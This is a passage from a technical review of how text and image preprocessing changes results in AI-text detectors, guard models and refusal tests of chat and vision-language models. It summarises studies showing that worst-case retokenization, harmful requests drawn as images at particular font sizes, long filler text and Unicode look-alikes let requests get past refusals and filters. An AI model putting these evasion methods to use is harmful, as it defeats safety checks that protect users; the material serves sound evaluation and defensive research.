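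These effects are large, but changing the model that wrote the text had a larger effect in the study. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did worse than chance (0.430) on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older model. It is therefore more important for an evaluator to document which models wrote the test documents than to document every cleaning step.

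Developers must also decide whether to normalize a detector's training text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on normalized and on raw text, then tested each on 672,000 rows of RAID, with and without normalization. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for the simpler of the paper's two designs.

| Training text | Test text | All machine text | Unaltered machine text only |
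|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |

The detector in the second row performed poorly. RAID contains several altered versions of the same articles, and normalization turned many of them into exact copies of the originals, which the training software discarded. The detector never saw look-alikes or zero-width characters in training, and at test time it caught 11.05% of documents with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width characters. A detector trained on raw text caught 85.78% and 73.80% without normalization at test time, and 96.98% of both with it.

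Rows with the same training text use the same trained detector, so random variation between training runs can't explain the differences between those rows. Comparisons between different training texts are less certain, because three training runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.68 points.

Mady and colleagues also tested two benchmarks, HC3 Plus and MAGE, that contain no such alterations. Turning normalization on or off at test time left AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, which suggests that normalizing ordinary English text is usually harmless for this detector. It did slightly change the detector's decisions, though. On one part of HC3 Plus, the detector trained on normalized text had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on human and on machine text) of 84.79% with normalization and 85.77% without. This is probably because the team set the cutoff on validation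 data that did include altered text, so normalization changed the cutoff.

### Line breaks as a giveaway

An ordinary pipeline can distort results even without an attacker. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific texts, three of which contained arXiv abstracts. In those three, most human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while machine abstracts more often came from an API as a single block. A simple classifier that saw only surface features, such as line breaks, punctuation and word length, reached an F1 of 0.997 on one collection. Normalizing the formatting lowered the score to 0.729.

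To test whether public detectors use this cue, they re-wrapped machine-written abstracts in the style of the human ones without changing a word. As a control, they re-wrapped the same abstracts in the machine style. On the three arXiv collections, the human style reversed 42% to 58% of the correct decisions of a widely used RoBERTa detector, over and above the control. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but that range matches the average drop in the detector's score.) The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed.

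The tokenizer determined whether a detector could use the cue. DeBERTa's tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces, and DeBERTa scored between 0.687 and 0.773 on the three collections. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them, and RoBERTa scored at least 0.995. But RoBERTa had learned little else. It averaged 0.333 on four benchmarks without the cue, which is what a detector scores by giving the same answer every time. Comparing the two models only on the arXiv abstracts would therefore have led to choosing the wrong one. Normalizing the training text raised RoBERTa's average on the four benchmarks to 0.652.

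Removing markup can change a result even when the text itself stays the same. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied Russian texts with software that separates headings from prose before scoring. Removing the markers for emphasized text left every character of the full text unchanged but moved the boundary between heading and prose. This changed a confident verdict of machine authorship to one of human authorship for every model to which the test applied. Readers could not have identified the problem from a description such as "markup removed".

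Normalizing the format can help keep false-alarm rates low across layouts. *MELD* (2026) compares the same documents in eight layouts, including plain text, lists and tables. With format normalization, the false-alarm rate in the worst layout was between 0.8% and 1.0% for all four detectors tested.

### Filters that screen requests

A guard model is a classifier that screens requests to a chat model or its answers. There is much less evidence on how Unicode changes affect guard models. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) tested three guard models on chemical requests, with 13 risky compounds and 13 harmless controls. After a Unicode transformation, Meta's Llama Guard let through only one of the 13 control requests. Across all the rewrites, it blocked 34.1% of the control requests and 26.0% of the risky ones.

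Llama Guard seems to have been reacting to unfamiliar text, so a test with only risky requests would have been misleading here too. Thirteen requests are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but twelve blocked controls are unlikely to be due to chance.

A filter can check several versions of an input instead of relying on a single normalization. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that searches four versions of each input for suspicious patterns: the original, a normalized version, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lower case. This makes it harder for cleaning to remove evidence, but it can also produce more false alarms because each extra version gives a pattern another chance to match.

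Normalization cannot undo a change of words. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts without changing their meaning and counted how often six guard models changed their labels. Among texts that a model had confidently labeled unsafe, between 35.71% and 75.00% of the labels flipped, compared with less than 1% among those it had confidently labeled safe. The exact rates for the unsafe group should be treated with caution, because round values such as 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00% suggest that the group may have been small. Normalization has the same limitation when used with AI-text detectors. In *NormDetect* (2026), it did not change the detection rate for paraphrased, misspelled or alternatively spelled documents.

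### What truncation removes

Truncation is often harmless, but it matters when people paste in documents or hold long conversations. The 512-token limit in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* probably removed very little, because inputs averaged 84 tokens even with the earlier message included. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Longer inputs lose either their earlier context or their most recent content, depending on which end is cut.

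Where a text is cut can also give a detector an unintended clue. If evaluators cut only the machine texts mid-sentence, a missing full stop is enough to identify them. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) avoids this by cutting each text at the first sentence ending after 150 words.

Shortening texts also changes error rates directly. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, the detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 72% to 32%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 1%. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars remained stable. A length limit can therefore change how detectors rank in a comparison.

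Keeping the whole text can also cause guard models to miss harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful and harmless passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested guard models at total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 results, which count the strict and loose settings of some models separately, the share of harmful passages caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless passages correctly passed fell by only 1.3. The drop in harmful passages caught varied widely by model, from 86.36% to 0.09% for WildGuard and from 83.73% to 68.91% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

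Length alone explains only part of the fall. Chen and colleagues ran a control in which copies of the harmful passage filled the entire input, and detection fell from 85.41% to 67.50%. With harmless filler, it fell from 76.04% to 25.10%, mainly because harmful content made up a shrinking share of the text. A filter tested only on one-sentence requests could therefore perform much worse in a product that sends it whole conversations, even if no text is truncated.

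Splitting the input into pieces addresses both problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses overlapping windows, for example 1,024 tokens long with a new one starting every 512 tokens, so that no part of the input goes unchecked. But each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless documents that span 40 windows. Evaluators who split long inputs need to measure false alarms per document and not per window.

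### One string, many token sequences

Changing a character often has a large effect because it changes how the tokenizer splits the word. Mady and colleagues found that all three tokenizers they checked broke words with look-alike letters into fragments. A model can also receive unusual fragments when every character is correct.

Most current models use subword tokenizers, which split text into pieces ranging from single characters to whole words. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. It encodes new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so a given string always gets the same tokenization, called its canonical tokenization.

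The vocabulary usually allows many others. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, use the example of "cat" with a space in front, which is normally one token. It could also be the space followed by "cat", or the space and "c" followed by "at". A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap either is a token boundary or is not. That gives up to

2^(n − 1)

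sequences, or eight for the four characters of " cat". The real number is smaller for long strings because the vocabulary does not contain every possible piece, but it still grows exponentially with length.

Non-canonical sequences can arise by accident. If a program tokenizes "foot" and "ball" separately and joins the results, the model receives two tokens, even if its tokenizer would have encoded "football" as one. The same can happen wherever software attaches a prefix, a request or an example to text it has already tokenized. Tokenizing the complete string once avoids this problem.

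Different tokenizer versions can cause the same problem. If two versions share a vocabulary but split text by different rules, a prompt saved as token IDs under one version may be non-canonical under the other. If the versions number their tokens differently, the model receives the wrong text. Models can also generate a word in unusual pieces. In a long conversation, software that keeps those tokens gives the model a different history from software that converts each answer to text and tokenizes it again. Evaluators can check for all these cases by decoding the final sequence, tokenizing the text again and comparing the two token sequences, taking care with special tokens.

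### Ability survives better than refusal

Models can still answer questions well when prompts are tokenized in unusual ways. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. They split the prompts into tokens at random or into single characters, and gave the models no further training. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

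| Model | Random tokenization | Character level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted figures of 93.4% and 90.8% are for the best of the three models. OLMo lost more than a quarter of its performance under random tokenization, and its accuracy on one set of easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. A different tokenization improved results on some tasks. Llama's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do.

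This robustness appeared during instruction tuning. Base models given prompts split into single characters tended to produce misspelled nonsense, although some of it still related to the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model read such prompts as if they contained spelling mistakes, and that only base models try to continue in the same style.

None of the 20 benchmarks measures refusals. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, show why good scores on them do not establish that retokenization leaves refusals unchanged. They began by splitting one token into two, the smallest possible change, and measured how this affected the probability that a base version of OLMo-2-7B assigned to a fixed continuation. They tried all 526 possible splits in 20 sentences.

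Most splits had little effect. The median split lowered the continuation's log-probability by 0.11 nats, which reduces its probability by about 10%, and 39.2% of splits made the continuation more likely. But the worst split lowered the log-probability by 4.02 nats, which cuts the probability to about one fifty-sixth. Among the splits that made the continuation less likely, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total drop, so an average over many splits would hide the few with large effects.

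Wolf and colleagues then used two probes to study the instruction-tuned version of the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to find out what information they contain. The first probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activations just before the model begins its answer. The second identified which of six topics a harmful request was about. The researchers trained both probes on prompts with canonical tokenization, then applied them without retraining to other tokenizations of 63 harmful prompts.

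| Tokenization | Requests the refusal probe recognized as harmful | Requests with the correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the worst case | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Worst case found by a search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Someone who controls the token sequence can choose one that makes a model less likely to refuse. The last row shows the effect of such a choice inside the model. Compared with random splitting, it nearly halved the number of requests that the refusal probe recognized, but it made the topic no harder to identify. Random splitting had already lowered accuracy on the topic, though it stayed well above the 35% that always guessing the same topic would achieve. The model apparently still had a fair idea of what the request was about, even though the signal that normally leads to a refusal was weaker.

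A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so Wolf and colleagues also took 80 prompts whose worst-case tokenization had produced an unsafe answer and added the missing refusal signal back to the activations. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and unsafe answers fell to 5.0%. Adding a random signal of the same strength left unsafe answers at 92.5%. This is good evidence that the refusal mechanism still worked and that the unusual tokens had failed to trigger it. The probe and intervention results cover only one 7-billion-parameter model.

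One proposed remedy is consistency training, which trains a copy of the model to behave the same way on other tokenizations of a prompt as a frozen copy does on the canonical one. The answers stay in canonical tokenization, so the model does not learn to write in odd fragments. In the main version, the success rate of worst-case tokenizations fell from 40.0% to 2.0%. The same training without the unusual tokenizations reduced it only to 32.5%, so most of the reduction came from exposure to them.

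The model's refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest rose only from 6.5% to 6.8%, so it had not simply started refusing more of everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts gave the same protection but raised those refusals to 23.5%. After consistency training, the original refusal probe detected 92.1% of harmful requests even in their worst-case form.

The trained models lost some accuracy on general benchmarks, and every version of the training made Llama-3.2-3B refuse more harmless requests. The training needed harmful prompts, since harmless ones alone left the attack's success rate at 31.5%. Protection against other kinds of attack was uneven, and one succeeded more often against two of the three models after the main version of the training.

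### Accidents and worst cases

A worst-case tokenization is unlikely to occur by accident, because someone has to search for it and then send token IDs directly to the model, which a person typing into a chat window can't do. The 40% success rate is relevant to open-weight models and to any API that accepts tokens, but it does not estimate how much an ordinary software error would change a refusal rate.

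Random splitting is a better guide, but it is still extreme, because joining two token lists usually changes only the few tokens around the join. Wolf and colleagues found that OLMo gave unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts when they split harmful prompts at random, adding 21 to 40 tokens, compared with none under canonical tokenization. Typing errors are closer to everyday use. Eight random character substitutions per prompt raised unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%, although eight errors are a lot for a one-sentence request.

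Neither tokenization study measures how a joined token list or a change of tokenizer version affects refusal rates. The single-split results suggest that most such errors make no difference and a few make a large one, but they come from a base model continuing ordinary sentences. An error in test software also tends to recur at the same place in every prompt, so its effects may not average out as those of random splits would. The missing whitespace token at the start of Llama-2's turn was an error of this kind, and it changed an attack's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

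The AI-text detector studies show that normalization matters a great deal for deliberately altered text and for benchmarks with telltale formatting, but little for clean English prose. The evidence on refusals by chat models has a similar gap, since none of these studies compares NFC with NFKC, raw with collapsed whitespace, or one input limit with another on the same set of ordinary requests. The experiment would need only an existing benchmark with both harmful and harmless requests, and a few differently preprocessed versions of it.

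## Image inputs and resizing in refusal tests

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Software must first fit each image to the model's limits, which can damage a request more than any of the text preprocessing steps do. For example, shrinking a screenshot may make its text unreadable, while collapsing whitespace leaves a sentence readable. Attaching an image, even a blank one, can also change how readily a model refuses.

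### From pixels to image tokens

Most systems limit image size and shrink, cut up or reject any file that exceeds the limit. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height replaces every 16 pixels with one, and the interpolation method is the rule for calculating the new pixel. The simplest method copies one of the old pixels, so a thin pen stroke can vanish. Others take a weighted average, which leaves the stroke gray and blurred.

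Cropping keeps the original sharpness but discards everything outside the crop. Tiling cuts the image into pieces and sends them to the model separately, usually with a small copy of the whole image. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) explains that early models such as LLaVA-1.5 resized every image to one fixed resolution, while later ones use tiles or accept images at their original size up to a limit. The model then divides the result into small square patches and converts them into image tokens, which it reads along with the text tokens.

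Suppose a screenshot is 2048 × 1152 pixels, with capital letters 20 pixels tall, and a test script shrinks it to a width of 512 pixels. The scale factor is 512 / 2048 = 1/4, so the image becomes 288 pixels tall and the letters 5 pixels tall. If each patch covers 32 × 32 pixels, the number of patches falls from 64 × 36 = 2,304 to 16 × 9 = 144.

Current models can read letters down to about 5 pixels tall. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes on plain gray backgrounds. On an image 1024 pixels wide, each model could read half the codes once the capitals reached a height between 4 and 6 pixels, depending on the model. They also worked out the rules each company's service uses to process an image before passing it to the model. The last column below applies those rules to the screenshot.

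| Service and setting | Limit | Letter height after processing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, newer models | 2576 pixels on the long side, 4,784 tokens | 20 pixels |
| Claude, older models | 1568 pixels on the long side, 1,568 tokens | about 14 pixels |
| Gemini, default | 1,120 tokens | about 20 pixels |
| Gemini, "low" | 280 tokens | about 13 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | Full size, but rejects images over 30,000 patches | 20 pixels |
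| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 2,500 patches | 20 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B, hosted | 16,384 tokens | 20 pixels |

Most of these services would leave the screenshot intact, so the evaluator's own script could easily do the most damage. Larger images fare worse. On an 8000 × 6000 pixel background, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 12.0 pixels tall, and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 26.7 at its lowest setting. OpenAI's default rejected images of that size with an error. A test script that counts missing answers as refusals would record such an error as a safe response, even though the model never received the request.

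Resizing can change answers even when it neither adds nor removes detail. Schild and de Melo enlarged the images in 1,000 visual questions. Some models did better at 1.5 times the original size and then declined as the images grew further, while others declined from the first enlargement. One likely reason is that resizing changes which parts of a picture share a patch. JPEG compression seems to matter less for ordinary questions. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested its models at a single compression level and found that only one changed any answers, 2.7% of them in one category and 5.3% in another.

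These three studies measure perception, so an evaluator can use them to judge whether a model is likely to read a request, but not whether it will refuse.

### Refusals with a blank image attached

In the blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues, the whole request stays in the text, so the results don't depend on whether a model can read text in an image. They tested 17 open-weight models from nine families. Five of the models can run with reasoning on or off, which gives 22 model settings. Each model received 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, all from the OR-Bench benchmark. No request mentioned an image. The models answered every request once as plain text and once with a white 1024 × 768 pixel image attached.

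In 17 of the 22 settings, the 95% interval for the blank image's effect on the refusal threshold, c, excluded zero. Ten of those settings became stricter and seven became looser. The table shows eight of the 22 settings, with refusal rates in percent. A negative change in c means more refusals.

| Setting | Harmless: text only | Harmless: blank image | Harmful: text only | Harmful: blank image | Change in c |
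|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8 | 23.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 77.6 | 96.9 | 98.5 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 | 27.8 | 97.5 | 93.4 | +0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 56.8 | 71.9 | 87.2 | 95.4 | −0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 20.9 | 4.8 | 61.8 | 29.3 | +0.85 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 23.8 | +0.29 |
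| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4 | 71.1 | 98.6 | 98.9 | +0.12 (not clear) |

Qwen3-VL-2B had the largest rise in refusals of harmless requests, at 34.1 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5 Clean had the largest fall in refusals of harmful requests, at 32.5 points. Its refusal rate for these requests was more than twice as high with text alone as with a picture attached.

The blank image can affect closely related models in opposite ways. It made the Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and the Thinking edition looser by almost the same amount. The two LLaVA models, both released with a safety-training dataset called VLGuard, also shifted in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues don't know what determines the direction, so evaluators have to measure it for each model.

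In all 14 settings where the image clearly changed refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, the two changed in the same direction, as expected if the image shifts the threshold for refusing. Pixtral doesn't fit this pattern. With the image, it refused half as many harmful requests but about the same number of harmless ones, so it mainly got worse at telling them apart (its d' fell by 0.75). The image also affected at least one of the other five settings. Qwen3.8-27B counts as "not clear", but its refusals of harmless requests clearly fell, by ten points. Four of those five settings belong to Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, which are newer than the Qwen3-VL models. The effect may be weakening, but two models from one developer are weak evidence of that.

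Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the content of the image mattered. They replaced the blank image with an everyday photograph, and then with twenty photographs in rotation. Across the 22 settings, the shifts correlated with those from the blank image at 0.97 for the single photograph and 0.93 for the rotating set.

Image size made little difference either, although it was tested in only 17 settings. Fifteen of those had shown a clear shift with the standard blank image, and in all 15, using smaller, larger or multiple blank images moved the threshold in the same direction. For Qwen3-VL-2B, c fell by 0.76 when the image took up 194 tokens and by 0.77 when it took up 3,074. Size did matter for a few models, such as MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, where the shift grew from 0.74 with the smallest images to 1.22 with the largest.

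An image also makes the input longer, so Zhang and colleagues tried neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings, the filler had a much smaller effect than the image or an effect in the opposite direction. In the other four, which cover three models, it shifted the threshold about as much as the image or more, so length could explain the result in those models.

The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the shifts. A second judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, agreed with the first on 95.3% of 85,927 answers. Under the second judge, 18 settings showed clear shifts, and 16 of these were also clear under the first judge, all in the same direction. With 22 comparisons, about one interval would exclude zero by chance even if the image had no effect. After a correction for this, 16 of the original 17 shifts were still clear.

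The image seems to act on the final decision to refuse, at least in MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B. In the models tested, each token's internal state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an image placed after the request can't change how the model processed the request itself. Yet the threshold shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with that order. In MiMo-VL, the blank image cut refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%. When Zhang and colleagues stopped all later tokens from drawing on the image tokens, the rate went back up to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the average change that the image made to the model's internal state just before the answer, and added it to 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, while a random change of the same size gave 39. A similar test on Kimi-VL gave no clear result.

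The study used greedy decoding and one benchmark. It tested only open-weight models, so its results don't cover hosted products with extra filters. It also counted refusals without grading the answers. LLaVA may have given useless replies to some of the harmful requests it stopped refusing.

### The disagreement over text and images

Zhang and colleagues say their result refutes *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text and not the image. Li and colleagues were looking for the individual neurons that make vision-language models (VLMs) refuse, and they compared refusal rates as a first step. They tested ten models on 472 harmful requests under eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, an unrelated photograph and a harmful picture. They also paired the images with harmless requests.

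Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in every condition. With a blank image, the refusal rate changed by less than two percentage points in six of the ten. Qwen3-VL-2B changed the most, from 85.6% to 95.6%. Li and colleagues described it as an exception that becomes stricter when given any image.

Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose the requests. They kept a harmful request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, so the refusal rate started at 93% on average. Their harmless requests were everyday instructions that models almost never refuse, so that refusal rate started near zero. When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, even a sizable shift in the threshold, c, barely changes it. Lowering c by 0.5 raises a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, but it raises 97% only to 99%, and 2% only to 6%. OR-Bench's harmless requests are closer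 to the borderline, and individual models in the blank-image study refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them as plain text.

If this explanation is right, Li and colleagues' data should contain some of the same threshold shifts. Six models appear in both studies, and the published refusal rates are enough to calculate the change in c.

| Model | Change in c, from Li and colleagues' rates | Change in c, Zhang and colleagues |
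|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.21 | +0.11 (not clear) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | −0.01 | +0.08 (not clear) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +0.01 | +0.26 without reasoning, −0.15 with it |

The figures in the middle column are rough because, in these units, a handful of answers can greatly shift a rate near 0% or 100%. Still, the two large shifts appear in both studies with the same sign and similar sizes, even though the studies used different requests and judges. The other models' results changed little in either study. The measurements therefore mostly agree, and the dispute is largely about how to summarize them.

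A refusal rate of 97% can still fall a long way, so a ceiling effect can't hide a large shift toward compliance. The choice of models matters more for such shifts. Li and colleagues didn't test LLaVA-1.5, MiMo-VL, Pixtral or GLM-4.6V-Flash, the models in which the blank image reduced refusals of harmful requests the most.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that the conclusion is incorrect seems too strong. Li and colleagues limited it to requests that nearly all the models refuse, but the blank-image study left out that condition when quoting them. Zhang and colleagues' own data also support the word "primarily". In all 22 settings, switching from a harmless request to a harmful one changed refusals more than adding a blank image did, since d' was larger than the shift in c. The text does matter most, but the image can still change a refusal rate by 30 points, so a text-only test is a poor guide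 to how a model will behave with pictures.

Other results from Li and colleagues also suggest that the image itself affects refusals. An unrelated photograph raised refusals of everyday harmless requests in all ten models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the rate rose from 6.1% to 37.1%. They also gave every model the same harmless typed request, which was to list the steps for the activity in a picture. With harmful pictures, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% across models.

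### Requests drawn as pictures

Resolution and font matter most when the request is written in the image. A model may then refuse, comply or fail to read the request, and scorers often don't separate failing to read from refusing. Li and colleagues instructed their judge to count a generic non-answer as a refusal, which could include "I can't make out the text". If so, shrinking an image until the text is unreadable would produce a very high safety score.

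Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, rendered 1,000 attack prompts as black text on a white square 1024 pixels wide, in twelve font sizes. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of the sizes.

| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
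| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Plain text, no image | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

The rates climb steeply up to about 10 pixels and then level off. The rates at 6 pixels are probably low because the text is hard to read. Capitals in a 6-pixel font are only about 4 pixels tall, which is at the limit in Vohra and Xu's eye test. Differences among the larger sizes may be noise. When Balakrishnan and colleagues tested unaltered 20-pixel text again in a second experiment, Qwen's rate was 43.4% instead of 48.2%.

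Whether the test uses text or pictures can change how models compare. The attacks worked about equally well on Claude and Qwen when given as plain text, but almost three times as often on Qwen as on Claude when given as 20-pixel pictures.

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images of 770 harmful requests, each inside a role-play prompt, at a range of resolutions. Attacks almost never succeeded when the text was illegible. They succeeded most often at intermediate resolutions, where the models could still transcribe most of the text, and less often when the image was sharp. The results above suggest that making the text large enough is sufficient, but an evaluator who does only that could miss the resolutions at which attacks succeed most. In every model, the peak success rate was higher than the rate for plain text. Picking the best of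 many resolutions exaggerates this gap a little, but for most of the models the gap was far too large for this alone to explain it.

Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering a degraded picture interferes with the model's check for harm. As evidence, they report that a classifier for detecting signs of harmfulness inside the model found them in early layers when the picture was sharp, but only in later layers when it was degraded. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. The main experiment also had no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model's threshold for refusing shifted or the model got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

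Blur had opposite effects in the two studies. It made attacks succeed more often on both models that Song and colleagues tested with it, and less often on all four that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested. The studies used different models, prompts and blur strengths. An evaluator therefore can't assume that lower resolution makes a test either stricter or more lenient.

Several other rendering choices have large effects:

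- *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) measures prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant to hijack the model reading it. For one type of attack, widening the page from 704 to 1280 pixels raised the success rate by more than 25 points, and so did enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels. At the coarsest setting the models also answered ordinary questions about the documents less well, so part of the apparent protection came from poor legibility.
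- *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) finds that drawing a whole harmful instruction as an image raised attack success on average across three models. This is the reverse of Balakrishnan and colleagues' result for GPT-4o and Claude.
- Some systems discard image tokens to save computation. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, found that most methods for doing this made models less safe as they discarded more tokens, but one type made them safer.

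All of these experiments count successful attacks, not refusals. The closest thing to a direct test of how lettering affects refusals is in Li and colleagues' appendix, where they rendered the harmful requests as images in a standard font, in handwriting and as a poster. When they also typed the harmful request, the style changed no model's refusal rate by more than four percentage points. The style mattered more when they typed an unrelated harmless request instead. Gemma-4-31B then refused 32.1% of the time with the standard font, 21.6% with handwriting and 13.6% with the poster. A poster may differ from plain lettering in more than its font, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the typeface.

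*Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (Hua and West, 2026) found that models' detection of harmful content in images can fall as resolution rises.

How interpolation and JPEG quality affect refusals remains an open question. None of the experiments above compares two resizing methods or two compression levels on the same set of harmful and harmless requests.

### A usable description of image settings

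Li and colleagues describe their image processing in enough detail for another team to repeat most of it. If an image's longest edge exceeded 1024 pixels, they shrank that edge to 1024. They then passed the image to each model's own processor and kept the tiling built into the Qwen models. For the standard drawn text, they used the Python library PIL with a black 20-point monospace font on a white 512 × 512 pixel square.

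From these settings, a reader can calculate that the 2048-pixel screenshot would shrink by half and that its letters would be 10 pixels tall when they reached the model's processor, well above the limit in the eye test. A reader could not calculate this if the paper said only "We used default image settings."

The description leaves out the interpolation method, the file format and whether the image came before or after the text. The order made little difference for Qwen3-VL-8B, where a blank image raised refusals of harmless requests by 27.6 points when it came after the request and 29.6 points when it came before. But the order is worth reporting, because Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving the image changed attack success a lot in three models.

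*VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand text in images, describes its drawn text in more detail. It lists four fonts, four sizes from 9 to 48 points, an image width of 800 pixels, the margins, and a resolution of 72.27 dots per inch. Readers need the resolution to convert point sizes to pixels. A 20-point font is 20 pixels high at 72 dots per inch and 40 pixels high at 144.

With a hosted model, the evaluator never sees the resized image. The service does report how many tokens it used, though, and Vohra and Xu found that these counts matched the known size rules for every eye-test image that the services accepted. GPT-6.1 Sol counts 1.2 tokens per patch, so the full screenshot should use about 2,765 tokens and a copy shrunk to 512 pixels about 173. An evaluator who logs that number can tell which of the two the model received. (This works less well for Gemini, where images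 of very different sizes can use the same number of tokens.)

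## Compression and resizing in tests of AI-generated image detectors

Detectors of AI-generated images often rely on fine pixel patterns that people can't see, because good fakes look like photographs. Compression and resizing alter those patterns. They also leave patterns of their own, which a detector can mistake for signs that an image is real or fake. By contrast, a model can usually still read a screenshot after mild compression because the letters keep their shape.

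### What JPEG keeps and discards

JPEG is the usual format for photographs. Under the JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992), an encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers called frequency coefficients. One gives the block's average level, and the other 63 describe how it varies, from broad gradients to fine texture. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a value from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number.

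Suppose a coefficient is 37 and its table value is 10. The encoder divides 37 by 10 and stores the rounded result, 4, which the decoder multiplies by 10 to get 40. If the table value is 100, the encoder stores 0 and the pattern the coefficient represents disappears. Tables typically have larger values for fine texture, where a generator's traces often lie.

The JPEG standard has no default quantization tables, so "quality" is a setting defined by the software. According to Arch Linux's manual for *cjpeg*, a common JPEG encoder, quality scales the tables and runs from 0 to 100, with a default of 75. People can rarely see improvement above about 95, and even a setting of 100 loses some information. Another program may use different tables for the same number, so evaluators should report both the program and the quality setting.

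JPEG's rounding leaves a trace because the decoded coefficients cluster around multiples of the values in the quantization table. PNG compression is lossless, so a JPEG converted to PNG keeps that trace, and a PNG extension doesn't show that an image was never a JPEG. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) left one generator's images out of its tests because the PNG files turned out to be converted JPEGs.

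### How file history gives away the answer

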